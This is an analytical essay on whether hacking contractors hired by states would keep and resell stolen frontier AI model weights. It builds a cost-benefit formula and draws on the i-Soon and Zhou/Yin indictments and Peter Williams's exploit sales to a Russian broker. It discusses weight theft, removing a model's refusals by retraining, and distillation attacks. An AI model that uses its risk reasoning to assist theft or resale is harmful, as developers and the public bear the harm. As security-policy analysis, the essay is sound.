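# Would a hacking contractor keep and resell stolen AI model weights?

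## The contractor's choice and what it depends on

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The developer, the company that builds the model, produces them by running huge amounts of text and other data through a network and adjusting the numbers until the output improves. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computers can run the model, with or without the developer's permission. This makes the weights of a frontier model (one at or near the best capability that exists at the time) an obvious target for foreign governments, which may hire private hackers to steal them. The hackers might then keep a copy and sell it to someone else. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on the price, what the government that hired them could do to them, how many other parties could use the file, and how easily anyone could trace the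 leak.

Model weights attract thieves because training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Both models are old now, but thieves exploit this kind of gap. Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, added in an interview that a thief also escapes the developer's controls, because nobody monitors the queries any more and further training can remove the refusals that the developer built in (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). The weights also reveal some of the developer's methods, as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026),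 so even a rival with a good model might want them.

A contractor could in principle rent out access to the stolen model instead of selling the file. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in a computer's memory, says a competitor can serve a stolen model "at negligible marginal cost". In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he calls hastily written, Banerjee doubts that thieves could profit this way, because even a state such as Russia lacks the chips and the scale to match OpenAI's prices. He seems right about the contractor at least. Copying the file costs almost nothing, but serving customers takes a data centre, and a small hacking firm has even less hardware than a state, so it is left with selling the file.

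### Patron and contractor

A contractor is a private firm or freelancer that a state pays to hack for it but does not employ as an officer. The patron is the state agency behind the contractor, and the term also covers agencies that merely tolerate or protect hackers. Capable states have their own hackers, but Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, in *Can States Calculate the Risks of Using Cyber Proxies?* (2016), say that outsiders offer skills and deniability, since a government can disown an operation that its own officers did not carry out. Tim Maurer's book *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018) sorts the arrangements by how tightly the state controls the hackers. Under delegation, the state directs and supervises them. Under orchestration, it supports a group that shares its aims but gives it more freedom. Under what Maurer calls sanctioning, it knows what the hackers are doing and lets them continue.

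Both works rest on what economists call the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) hires another (the agent) whose conduct it cannot fully observe. The principal cannot tell reliable agents from unreliable ones before hiring, and afterward it cannot see whether the agent is doing the job or serving his own interests. The usual remedies are to watch the agent more closely or to make loyalty worth more to him than disloyalty.

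A patron would struggle to check that a contractor has kept no copy of stolen weights. Unlike a thief who hands over a painting, the contractor may still have any number of copies after delivery. The patron can run the delivered model to confirm that the theft succeeded. It can also insist on deletion and watch the contractor wipe a disk, but it won't know whether there is a second disk. RAND observed that frontier models take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice. That helps the developer, whose network the file has to leave, but does little for a patron once the file is on the contractor's own equipment. A patron could prevent private copies by keeping the whole operation on its own premises and machines, but it would then be managing the contractor's people much like employees and would lose much of the deniability it hired them for.

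A contractor may also be a team, and any member could keep a copy of the weights. Nevo described a similar problem at AI companies to Rodriguez and Harris. Suppose a company gives 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98% sure that each is honest. The chance that all 50 are honest is 0.98^50, or a little over a third. By the same calculation, the chance that at least one member of a ten-person hacking team keeps a copy is 18%, whatever the firm's owner decides. This calculation assumes that the members act independently, but colleagues who share an office and a grievance do not. The 98% figure is also too high for people who steal for a living.

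### Four choices and a formula

After delivery the contractor can do one of four things:

- deliver the weights and delete every copy
- keep a copy and not sell it
- sell a copy once
- sell copies repeatedly.

Deleting earns the agreed fee and the prospect of more work, and makes a convenient zero point against which to measure the rest. A single sale beats it when

sP − dF − C > 0.

P is the price and s is the chance of being paid. F is everything the contractor loses if punished, including future contracts, and d is the chance of being caught and punished. C is the cost of making the sale. The cost of the theft is left out because the patron has already covered it. A contractor can therefore accept a price that would lose money for an independent thief, who has to recover the cost of the break-in.

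Rearranging gives the break-even risk, the chance of punishment at which a sale stops being worthwhile:

d* = (sP − C) / F.

If the price is $2 million, the chance of payment is 60%, selling costs $0.2 million and punishment would cost the contractor $10 million, then the expected receipts are $1.2 million, the net gain before punishment is $1 million, and d*, the break-even risk of punishment, is 10%. A contractor who puts the risk below 10% expects to gain by selling. These figures are illustrative; an estimate for frontier weights needs prices and penalties from real cases. Changing one input at a time shows how much each affects d*.

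| Change to the example | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Chance of payment falls to 30% | 4% |
| Price doubles to $4 million | 22% |
| Loss if punished doubles to $20 million | 5% |
| Loss if punished falls to $1 million | 100% |

In the last row, the sale is worthwhile unless punishment is certain. If the chance of payment drops to 10%, however, expected receipts only cover the selling costs, and the sale is pointless whatever the risk of punishment. The chance of payment deserves more attention than it usually gets, because neither side can go to court. A seller who delivers first may never be paid, and a buyer who pays first may get junk.

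The risk d also has two parts. Somebody must discover that the weights have spread and trace them to this contractor, and somebody must then act on it. If the first has a 40% chance and the second 25%, d is 10%. A patron embarrassed by its role in the theft might prefer to do nothing, or to act quietly.

Keeping a copy unsold brings in no money, but it costs almost nothing and lets the firm sell later. The value of that option depends a good deal on the patron's future behaviour. Suppose that $6 million of the $10 million loss in the example consists of future contracts. If the patron stops hiring the firm, F falls to $4 million and the break-even risk rises from 10% to 25%, so a copy that was not worth selling before may become worth selling even if the price and the risk of being caught stay the same. The stored copy does lose value as better models appear. Rodriguez raised this point,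 and Nevo replied that it depends on the use. A buyer competing for the technological lead cares about newer models, while a buyer who wants to do one particular kind of harm may not. The patron is therefore in most danger if it falls out with the firm soon after the theft, before the copy has lost much value.

Whether the contractor should keep selling depends on whether the price holds. If each sale carries a 5% risk of getting caught, the first sale in the example yields $0.5 million on average. If the second buyer pays only half as much because a rival already has the model, the second sale loses $0.1 million on average and the contractor should stop. If the buyers are not rivals and the price holds, every further sale yields another $0.5 million on average, and the contractor has no reason to stop before getting caught. After five such sales, the chance of having been caught at least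 once is about 23%, and probably higher in practice because each buyer can also leak the file.

A seller can try to avoid the falling price by offering an exclusive sale, promising that nobody else will get the weights. But the buyer, like the patron, cannot check whether other copies exist. A sensible buyer will pay less for this promise because the seller is breaking the same one to a government. The ease of copying makes resale tempting, but it also lowers the price of even the first copy sold.

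### Crime as a calculation

The formula descends from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treated offenders as people who compare what they expect to gain from a crime with what they expect to lose. Becker wrote the offender's prospects as

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where Y is the income from the offence, p the probability of conviction, f the punishment expressed in money, and U the value the offender puts on a given sum. If every dollar counts the same to the offender, the expression shrinks to Y − pf. Adding the chance that a buyer does not pay, and the cost of selling, gives the contractor's version.

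In that simple form, certainty and severity are interchangeable. A 10% chance of losing $10 million deters as much as a 1% chance of losing $100 million. A government might prefer the second, because threatening a larger penalty costs less than paying for more investigators. Actual offenders seem not to treat the two alike. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) found that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and that most of this effect comes from the certainty of being caught. It found little evidence to support lengthening sentences that are already long. Becker had noted that, in his model, such behaviour implies that offenders like risk. An equally possible explanation is that people give little thought to a distant punishment or do not know how severe it is.

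Nagin's evidence comes mostly from ordinary crime, police patrols and prison terms. A contractor facing a security service is in a different situation, with penalties that may be of a different order, so the finding applies here only as a tendency. It still matters for a patron who is bad at detecting sales. To deter the sale in the example, F must exceed $1 million divided by d, which is $20 million if the contractor sees a 5% risk of being caught and $100 million if he sees a 1% risk. Few contractors have $100 million to lose, so at that point the patron is relying on prison or worse. If Nagin's result holds here even roughly, the heavier threat will deter less than this calculation implies.

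Good pay can also give a contractor a reason not to resell stolen weights. Becker and George Stigler argued in a 1974 paper on law enforcement that officials who earn more than they could elsewhere have a reason to stay honest, because dismissal would cost them the difference. Similarly, a hacking firm that expects to earn $1.5 million a year more from its patron than from its next-best work, for four more years, has $6 million at stake, not counting the risk of prison. A patron that pays badly or hires for single jobs gives up this deterrent. So does one that merely tolerates its hackers, since they have no contract to lose. They may still rely heavily on its protection, though, and losing that can expose them to every other government they have robbed.

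Some of the pressure on contractors could come from efforts to deter the states they work for. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research what would most improve AI security. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first in importance. Such a strategy would affect a contractor only if its patron feared blame for copies that spread beyond the patron's control and policed its hackers accordingly.

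The main objection to this analysis is that people who sell secrets do not calculate this way. They misjudge the danger, are in debt, or want to get back at an employer. Rodriguez and Harris record Nevo's remark that fun is a surprisingly common motive among less capable hackers. The objection is largely correct about how people decide, and it changes how one should use the formula.

A contractor acts on the risk he believes he runs. If the true risk in the example is 20% and he believes it is 2%, he will sell, although the sale loses $1 million on average. A contractor in debt values the first dollars more than later ones, which a calculation in plain dollars leaves out. Grievance can be counted as an extra gain. If revenge is worth $1 million to the seller, the break-even risk in the example doubles to 20%. The formula can't predict what a particular hacker will do, but it can be used to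 compare the same person under different conditions. A lower price or a more watchful patron should make a sale less likely, even for the angry and the indebted. When the price and the penalty are both on record, as with Peter Williams, who sold American hacking tools to a Russian broker, one can also calculate how small the risk would have had to be for the sale to make sense. Nearly all known cases involve people who were caught, so they make detection look likelier, and sellers more foolish, than the full set of cases would.

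### Who could steal weights, and who has

Contractors face this choice only if they can get the weights. RAND ranks attackers in five categories of "operational capacity", which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse. The people, time and money listed for each category are for a single operation, and the budgets are upper limits.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
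| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

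The categories are rough divisions of a continuous scale, and each includes the abilities of those below it. RAND pairs them with five security levels for developers. A company at level 3 can probably stop an OC3 attack, and a company at level 4 can probably stop most OC4 attacks. Insiders share a category with criminal gangs because defending against either takes a similar investment, even though insiders rely on their access and gangs on their skill.

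A private hacking firm working alone looks like OC3. With a patron behind it, it can move up to OC4, which by definition includes state resources such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. A disloyal contractor therefore risks, among other losses, falling back to OC3. The scale also suggests that the resale problem is most serious when an OC4 effort is enough to steal the weights, because a contractor could well end up with a complete copy. If only an OC5 operation can get past a developer's defenses, the patron will probably run the theft itself, with hundreds of its own people, and a contractor may handle a piece of the work without ever holding the whole file.

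The public record has no confirmed example of a hacking contractor keeping or reselling stolen model weights. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had irreversibly leaked. Nevo identified them in August of that year as Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's Miqu. People who already had access put those weights online. Neither company had guarded them closely, and Nevo did not count either leak as the sort of theft that worried him.

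Distilling a model doesn't give anyone a copy of its original weights to resell. It means asking the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, which produces a new model with different weights. News about distillation can nevertheless look like news of stolen weights. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three American agencies accused six China-based firms in September 2026 of large-scale distillation of models including Claude, GPT and Gemini. An article in Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, calling this "theft via distillation", and RAND lists distillation among the ways to attack a model.

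The other case is an ordinary criminal hack. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported on 10 November that criminals had twice broken into Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. In the second breach they reached development machines and took billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data". That phrase is broad, but there is no mention of weights in Fireworks's statements or in Greig's account of them.

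It is unclear how much this silence proves. Many of the national security specialists whom RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. By Nevo's estimate, the Russian group behind the SolarWinds intrusion, which reached several American government departments through a software update, was inside its victims' networks for about 14 months before it was discovered. A state that stole frontier weights in early 2026 could easily still be keeping the theft secret in December. A resale would be somewhat harder to hide than the theft, because it involves a buyer who may talk or leak. But there may also be no known resales because few or no weights have been stolen, and nobody outside a few governments knows how many thefts there have been. Evidence on prices and penalties has to come from cases in which people stole and sold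 other things.

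## Zhou Shuai, Yin Kecheng and the sale of stolen data to Chinese agencies

American charges against a group of Chinese hackers describe in detail how contractors sell stolen files to a state. On 5 March 2025, prosecutors in Washington unsealed two indictments for stealing data from American organisations and selling it, one against Yin Kecheng alone and one against Yin and Zhou Shuai. The same day, prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against two Chinese police officers and eight employees of i-Soon, a hacking firm that bought data from Zhou. All twelve were at large. The charges are accusations and the defendants are presumed innocent, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, noted in *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims*.

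China rejects such accusations. When a break-in at the US Treasury became public at the end of 2024, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called such claims groundless and said China opposes all hacking. American officials later tied the break-in to Yin. In 2026 Italy extradited another alleged contract hacker, Xu Zewei, to the United States. A ministry spokesman criticised that decision, according to The Record's *Italy extradites alleged Chinese state hacker to US*.

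### The hacker and the broker

According to prosecutors, Yin mainly broke into networks and Zhou mainly sold the stolen data. Yin, born in 1986, once worked for Shanghai Heiying, a cybersecurity company that Zhou founded in 2010 and still controlled in 2025, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions China-based Hacker*. Zhou had been involved in hacking much longer. An FBI affidavit that the Justice Department (2025) filed to seize some of the men's internet accounts draws on Scott Henderson's 2007 book about Chinese hackers, *The Dark Visitor*. Henderson placed Zhou in the Green Army, a nationalist hacking group of the 1990s, and credited him with introducing the investor who persuaded its leading members to go into business.

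The first indictment, from 2018, accuses Yin of stealing data from three American defence contractors and two think tanks. The second, from 2023, covers June 2018 to November 2020 and lists seven American victims, including a defence technology company, a law firm, a hospital system and a county government. According to the Justice Department's *Indictment*, Yin also took data from a foreign conglomerate, and a server linked to him held scans of folders with names such as "Warship Design Centers". Zhou discussed prices with the others and brokered data from the conglomerate, two of the American victims, a foreign finance ministry and several other government bodies. Sometimes he sold the stolen files, and sometimes he sold access to the victim's network.

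The Treasury believes that in 2020 Zhou was working from a list of requirements that "almost certainly" came from Chinese intelligence. The list covered telecommunications and border-crossing data, and information on public servants and on people working in the media and religious research. In early 2021 he allegedly brokered the sale of documents from an American defence contractor. At least once, Yin passed sensitive data to Zhou, who then worked with an i-Soon employee to sell it, according to the FBI's *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks* (2025).

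A stolen file sold this way can pass through a freelancer, a broker and a hacking firm before it reaches an agency, and each of them can keep a copy. An agency that bought model weights this way would have to worry about copies held by people it had never hired. A hacker might also find it hard to resell weights without a broker, since Yin apparently needed Zhou to find customers. But a broker takes a share of the price and is one more person who knows about the sale.

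Prosecutors put no price on anything Zhou sold. The only payments the 2023 indictment values in dollars are about $466 in bitcoin that the group spent on renting servers. Yin told an associate in 2013 that he wanted to "break into a big target", and he hoped to buy a car with the proceeds. The Navy contractors identified as hacking targets in a related investigation held contracts worth over $710 million, according to *Joint Investigation Leads to Indictments of Chinese Nationals for Computer Hacking Campaign* (2025), a report by NCIS, the US Navy's criminal investigators. That figure reflects the importance of the contractors' work, not the market value of the files.

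### What i-Soon charged

Prices do appear in the i-Soon case. The firm was part of what Fortune (2025) calls a sprawling Chinese industry of private hacking contractors. The Justice Department's *Sealed Indictment* of its staff describes a company that at times had more than 100 employees. Its revenue was tens of millions of dollars in 2021, and its executives expected that to reach about $75 million by 2025. Its main customers were the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and the Ministry of Public Security, its national police. It dealt with at least 43 of their bureaus, charging them the equivalent of about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into and extra for analysing the contents.

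i-Soon cannot have made all its money from hacked inboxes. Even at the top price, it would have had to sell about 270 of them in a year to bring in $20 million. It also sold hacking software and trained police officers to break into accounts themselves.

i-Soon carried out some of the thefts on orders. In one case, a police officer allegedly gave the firm an administrator's username and password for a New York newspaper's website. In other cases, i-Soon hacked on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer. In Maurer's terms, the firm worked partly under delegation and partly under a looser arrangement in which the state neither chose the target nor paid in advance. The indictment gives several examples of what happened to the data afterwards.

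| Source of the emails | Period | Alleged dealings |
|---|---|---|
| Executive of a Hong Kong newspaper | 2017 | Hack at the police ministry's direction; data to the police, and by May to state security as well |
| Taiwan's foreign ministry | 2018 | Sale of inbox access to state security |
| American religious organisation | 2022–2023 | Offer of inbox access to both ministries, followed by further interest and direction |
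| New York State Assembly | 2022 | Offer to several state security offices |
| South Korea's foreign ministry | 2022 | Offer to state security by a former i-Soon executive |

The Hong Kong case comes closest to a contractor reselling data its patron had ordered. The police directed the hack in February 2017 and received the data. About three months later, i-Soon provided data from the same account to the intelligence service. But prosecutors do not allege that the intelligence service paid or that the police objected. Both agencies belong to the same state, and the police may have agreed to share. The episode shows that i-Soon still had the data, or access to the account, after delivery, but not that it deceived its patron.

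i-Soon could offer the same goods in several places because, according to the Justice Department, the bureaus sometimes operated independently of one another. A bureau that does not know what its neighbour has bought may pay for it again. The seller can also look for whoever cares most. When i-Soon's employees tried to sell the New York emails, they pointed the intelligence officers to a message from members of a religious group that is banned in China.

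This arrangement could give a contractor less reason to offer stolen model weights to foreign buyers, because selling a second copy to another Chinese agency is a fairly safe way to make more money. But a firm that expects to sell to several bureaus will also keep copies, and no single bureau can easily make it stop. The second effect looks stronger for frontier weights. A provincial police bureau can read a stolen inbox on an ordinary computer, but few of the 43 bureaus are likely to have the hardware to run a frontier model, so the contractor would have fewer safe buyers and would still have its copies.

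A contractor that hacks on its own initiative also has to recover the cost of the theft from sales, whereas the patron in the previous section had already covered that cost. The contractor may feel freer to sell the same data twice, because nobody ordered it or paid for exclusive rights to it.

### Did anyone outside the Chinese state buy?

No foreign buyer appears in the charges or the sanctions, and American officials have not named any final customer outside the Chinese state. The affidavit refers to "buyers in the PRC [People's Republic of China], including i-Soon". i-Soon was a private company, but it sold mostly to the two ministries, so it was a middleman in this trade.

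Two US government statements hint that other customers existed. In the wanted poster in *Yin Kecheng*, the FBI alleges that the men supplied various customers, "only some of whom" had connections to the Chinese government and military. When the Justice Department announced Xu's extradition in 2026, it described a wider pattern in which contractors steal indiscriminately and sell information that the Chinese government often does not want to "other third parties". Neither statement identifies these customers or places them outside China.

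Even if private buyers were common, these sales would be weak examples of disloyalty. Selling data that the government has turned down does it little harm, so it has little reason to punish the seller. But frontier weights would be among the things the government wanted most. A government that had paid to steal them would probably care a great deal if a rival got them too, and none of the recorded sales shows how a contractor behaves when its client cares that much.

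The charges mention no foreign buyer, which is some evidence that Zhou and i-Soon stayed loyal in this sense. Investigators had access to private messages, and a sale to a foreign government would have made their case more striking. However, the charges describe only some of the men's dealings, and prosecutors don't have to publish everything they know. A contractor who sold abroad would also have tried harder to hide those sales from Beijing than to hide his ordinary business from Washington.

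### American penalties

The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025) announced sanctions on Yin on 17 January 2025, describing him as affiliated with the Ministry of State Security and involved in the Treasury break-in. Sanctions on Zhou and his company followed in March. The sanctions freeze any property the men have in the United States and generally bar Americans from doing business with them. The State Department also offered up to $2 million for information leading to the arrest or conviction of either man.

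Such penalties may have had little deterrent effect. The Justice Department alleges that i-Soon's employees knew their work could lead to American charges and sanctions but did it anyway. Yin's 2018 indictment could hardly have deterred him, because it stayed sealed for almost seven years. The main danger for people in this position is arrest while traveling. Xu was arrested in Italy, and Zhou had applied for American visas in 2016 and 2019.

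A contractor risks these penalties for the theft itself, whether or not he later sells a second copy, so they do little to discourage resale unless the extra sale makes arrest more likely or the sentence longer. The added risk of reselling comes mostly from his patron, who could withhold future contracts, stop protecting him from extradition, or have him jailed at home. China has severely punished insiders for selling its own secrets abroad, but the American documents do not describe China punishing Zhou, Yin or i-Soon for selling to the wrong customer.

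The charges could still help a patron catch a disloyal contractor. An agency in Beijing may not know who else buys from its hackers, but it can now read an FBI poster alleging that some of Yin and Zhou's customers had no government ties. If American investigators traced stolen weights to a second buyer and published their findings, the patron could learn of the sale without investigating it. Leaked documents can also expose a contractor's business. The Record reported that a large leak in February 2024, apparently of i-Soon's documents, revealed contracts with public agencies and years of employees' chats.

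### Inbox fees and the value of weights

i-Soon's fees are tiny beside the figures attached to frontier models. The $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4 would have bought 1,040 inboxes at the firm's highest price. But nobody has to pay a thief what the developer spent, any more than a buyer of Navy documents has to pay the value of the Navy's contracts. The illustrative resale price of $2 million in the previous section is a more modest comparison, and it still equals 27 inboxes at the top price or 200 at the bottom one.

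A patron would surely pay more for a frontier model's weights than for someone's email, since the weights are far harder to steal. The inbox fees are therefore a poor guide to what a contractor would be paid for stealing weights. They are more useful for estimating what the contractor can expect to earn from future work for the patron. If the patron pays badly, the contractor has less financial reason to stay loyal.

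A freelancer who sells ten inboxes a year at $10,000 each and expects to continue for four years stands to lose at most $400,000 in future fees. If a single sale of weights would bring him $1 million after costs, as in the earlier example, losing that work would not deter him even if he were certain to be caught. The patron would have to rely on prison or something worse. A firm that sells 100 inboxes a year at $75,000 each and keeps a fifth of the money as profit would have $6 million at stake over the same period. That loss alone would make the same sale unprofitable if the risk of being caught were above 17%. The prices are i-Soon's, but the volumes and profit margin are invented.

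*Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers*, a notice from MCAC, a Maryland intelligence-sharing centre, reproduces an announcement that the two ministries "paid handsomely for stolen data". That may well be true of i-Soon as a company, but it shows little about how well its hackers did, because the indictment records what the firm charged and not what it paid them. An employee with access to the weights would compare the resale price with his salary, and he might care much less than the owner about the firm's next contract.

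He could also leave the firm. Chen Cheng, formerly i-Soon's chief operating officer, had already left when he allegedly offered state security the South Korean inboxes in late 2022. An associate had supplied the samples, so this is not a clear case of an employee leaving with data his firm had stolen. The associate never got back into the accounts, which left Chen with little more than the samples to sell. A former employee with a full copy of a model's weights could sell them without getting back into the developer's network.

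## Peter Williams and the sale of American hacking tools to a Russian broker

Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a company that makes hacking tools for the United States and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he secretly sold at least eight of its tools, or parts of them, to a Russian broker, which is roughly what a patron would fear from a contractor holding stolen weights. Unlike Zhou and Yin, he pleaded guilty, so most of the prices and dates come from facts he admitted.

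Trenchant's main products are exploits, programs that use a flaw in software to break into a device. The most valuable are zero-day exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker has not yet fixed. The American defence company L3Harris formed Trenchant in 2018 from two Australian firms, one of which had made the tool the FBI used to unlock a terrorist's iPhone in 2016, according to Zetter Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. Williams, an Australian, worked for his country's signals intelligence agency before entering the private sector. Prosecutors accuse neither Trenchant nor L3Harris of wrongdoing, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*.

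The buyer was Operation Zero, a St Petersburg broker that Decipher's *Former US Defense Contractor Sentenced to Jail For Selling Exploits* (2026) dates to 2021. It posts its prices online and describes itself as the only Russian platform that buys zero-day exploits. It resells them to customers outside NATO, including the Russian government.

### Eight contracts

Williams first contacted the broker in April 2022 under the name John Taylor. It is unclear whether Operation Zero ever learned who he was. He signed a separate written contract for each tool. Zetter Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) uses the court papers to give the terms of some of these contracts.

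| Date | Goods | Agreed payment |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | First tool | About $240,000, with more to follow if it worked and he kept it up to date |
| December 2023 | Second tool | $2 million |
| June 2025 | Eighth tool | $500,000, as $300,000 and two payments of $100,000 |
| Not public | Support for a tool already sold | $10,000 a month for at least three months |

Together the contracts were worth more than $4 million. If the three main sums are complete, the other five tools averaged about $250,000 each. Prosecutors have never said what software the tools attacked, so nobody outside the case can tell why the second one was worth eight times as much as the first. But the $2 million was within the range Operation Zero advertised in September 2023, when it offered between $200,000 and $20 million for some mobile phone exploits. According to prosecutors, Williams chose this broker because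 it paid the most.

A contractor with stolen weights would have no such price list. The $2 million contract matches the price assumed in the first section's example but doesn't confirm it, because exploits and models have different uses and different customers. The contract does show that a broker will agree to pay an anonymous seller that much for a single stolen file that it can test.

The tools were worth far more to Trenchant than to Williams. He told the FBI that the theft of just two of them had cost the company about $35 million, and prosecutors later adopted that figure and asked the court to make him repay it. He had been promised $4 million for all eight, about 11% of his estimate for two. His estimate may have been too high, but some gap makes sense, since Trenchant could presumably sell the same tool to several governments that trusted it, while Operation Zero was buying from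 a stranger.

### Payment in stages

Williams is known to have received about $1.3 million of the $4 million. He may have received more, because the court papers describe the upfront payments as exceeding that amount and give no total.

Operation Zero had good reasons to pay Williams in stages. A buyer cannot judge an exploit without running it, but may not need to pay after running it, so the two sides agreed on a first payment once the broker had confirmed that the code worked. The later payments gave Williams a reason to keep his tools working, since an exploit may stop working when the software's maker fixes the flaw, and its author can sometimes rewrite it to get around the fix. They may also have discouraged him from selling the tools elsewhere, because a widely used exploit is more likely to be noticed and blocked, which would end the payments.

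This arrangement meant Williams had to trust the broker, but there is no sign that Operation Zero cheated him. The last $100,000 for the eighth tool was due in September 2025, a month after he confessed, and other payments may have depended on support he never gave. The broker also had reason to keep its word because it wanted more tools from him and advertises publicly for other sellers.

Someone selling model weights would have less to bargain with after delivery. The developer cannot disable a stolen copy with a software update, so the buyer doesn't need the seller to maintain it. The buyer would still want to withhold some of the money, perhaps until it is satisfied no rival has the same model. A sensible seller would therefore count on little beyond the first payment. In the first section's example, the seller had a 60% chance of receiving $2 million. If he instead counted on a third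 of that price, the share Williams collected, he would expect about $0.67 million, or $0.47 million after the $0.2 million cost of selling. With $10 million to lose, his break-even risk would fall from 10% to about 4.7%.

Payment in stages also keeps the buyer and seller in contact for longer. When the FBI confronted Williams, it had copies of his contracts and receipts for his payments, and he was still waiting to be paid for the eighth tool.

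### An inquiry led by the thief

Trenchant discovered the leak in October 2024, when it learned, apparently from the FBI, that a foreign broker had some of its code. The company confirmed that a seller outside the United States was offering a component of one of its products, and it started an internal inquiry. Williams, who became general manager that month, supervised the person conducting the inquiry.

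According to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, the inquiry found no compromise of the company's secure network, except that a former employee had improperly gone online from a device meant to stay offline. Williams, who was in charge of the inquiry, had permission to see everything on that network, including the tools and the activity logs. Even with someone else in charge, an inquiry looking for a break-in could easily miss a person with that much legitimate access.

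In February 2025 Williams suspended a developer in the London office over a video call, saying that the company suspected him of working for another firm on the side. Trenchant later dismissed him. The developer learned from colleagues that the company believed he had leaked exploits for Chrome. He told TechCrunch that he worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to the Chrome ones. Prosecutors say Williams stood by while another man took the blame. The court papers do not establish whether Williams steered suspicion toward that man.

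Meanwhile the FBI had begun its own investigation, and Williams knew about it. In June 2025 he agreed to sell the eighth tool, and he delivered it days before a voluntary interview with agents on 2 July. He told them how an insider might have taken the code, and later admitted that he had taken it that way. On 6 August agents questioned him again for about an hour before showing him their evidence. He confessed, and Trenchant dismissed him that day.

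The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* says that Williams's dealings with the broker continued after his first FBI interview. Judging by the published dates, these later dealings seem to have been to collect payment, since he had already handed over the last tool.

His position probably made him feel safer than he was. He could see that his company's inquiry had gone wrong, and the developer's dismissal may have looked like the end of the matter, but he could not see what the FBI had collected. A contractor might make the same mistake if he knows how well he has hidden his copy of the weights without knowing whom his buyer has talked to.

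### How the risk adds up

Each additional sale gives a seller another chance to be caught. If every sale carries the same risk r, and the sales are independent of each other, the chance of having been caught after n sales is

1 − (1 − r)^n.

With a 10% risk per sale, the chance after eight sales is 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%.

| Risk per sale | After one sale | After four sales | After eight sales |
|---|---|---|---|
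| 2% | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 34% |
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 57% |
| 20% | 20% | 59% | 83% |

If each sale carries a 10% risk of being caught, a seller who considers one deal at a time can see each as fairly safe, yet by the seventh he is more likely than not to have been caught. We can't work out Williams's true risk per sale from his arrest, because one case would fit almost any row of the table.

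His sales weren't independent either. He sold all eight tools to one broker, and if that broker was careful with the first, it was probably careful with the rest, which would make the total risk lower than the formula's estimate. But the formula also leaves out any danger that remains after a sale. A tool that Williams sold in 2022 could still expose him years later, so his risk kept growing even in months when he sold nothing.

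Resale by the broker made this worse. Williams admitted that he had recognised his own code, which he had sold to Operation Zero, when a South Korean broker was using it. He still sold at least one more tool to the Russians after that. MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero* quotes a US Treasury statement that Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user". Some of the code may have ended up in Coruna, an iPhone exploit kit. If each of the eight tools reached three holders, and each holder had a 3% chance of exposing the seller, the total risk from those 24 chances would be 52%.

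Williams had to steal a different tool for every contract. A contractor with a model's weights could sell the same file each time, avoiding the risk of repeated thefts. He would still face a risk from his buyers, because he would have no more control over their copies than Williams had over the tools he sold.

### The sentence and the bill

On 24 February 2026, Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced Williams to seven years and three months in prison, followed by three years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for nine years. The two counts of trade secret theft carried up to ten years each, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. Williams will probably be deported to Australia after prison.

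He also had to forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency, a house in Washington that he had bought for about $1.5 million, and luxury goods. The charging document, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025), lists 22 watches, several of them fake Rolexes.

The court cancelled a May 2026 hearing on how much Williams owed his employer and ordered him to pay Trenchant and L3Harris $10 million, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*. With the $1.3 million in restitution he had already agreed to, the total came to $11.3 million, less than a third of the $35 million prosecutors wanted. The companies' evidence about their losses is sealed, so the reason for the smaller figure isn't public.

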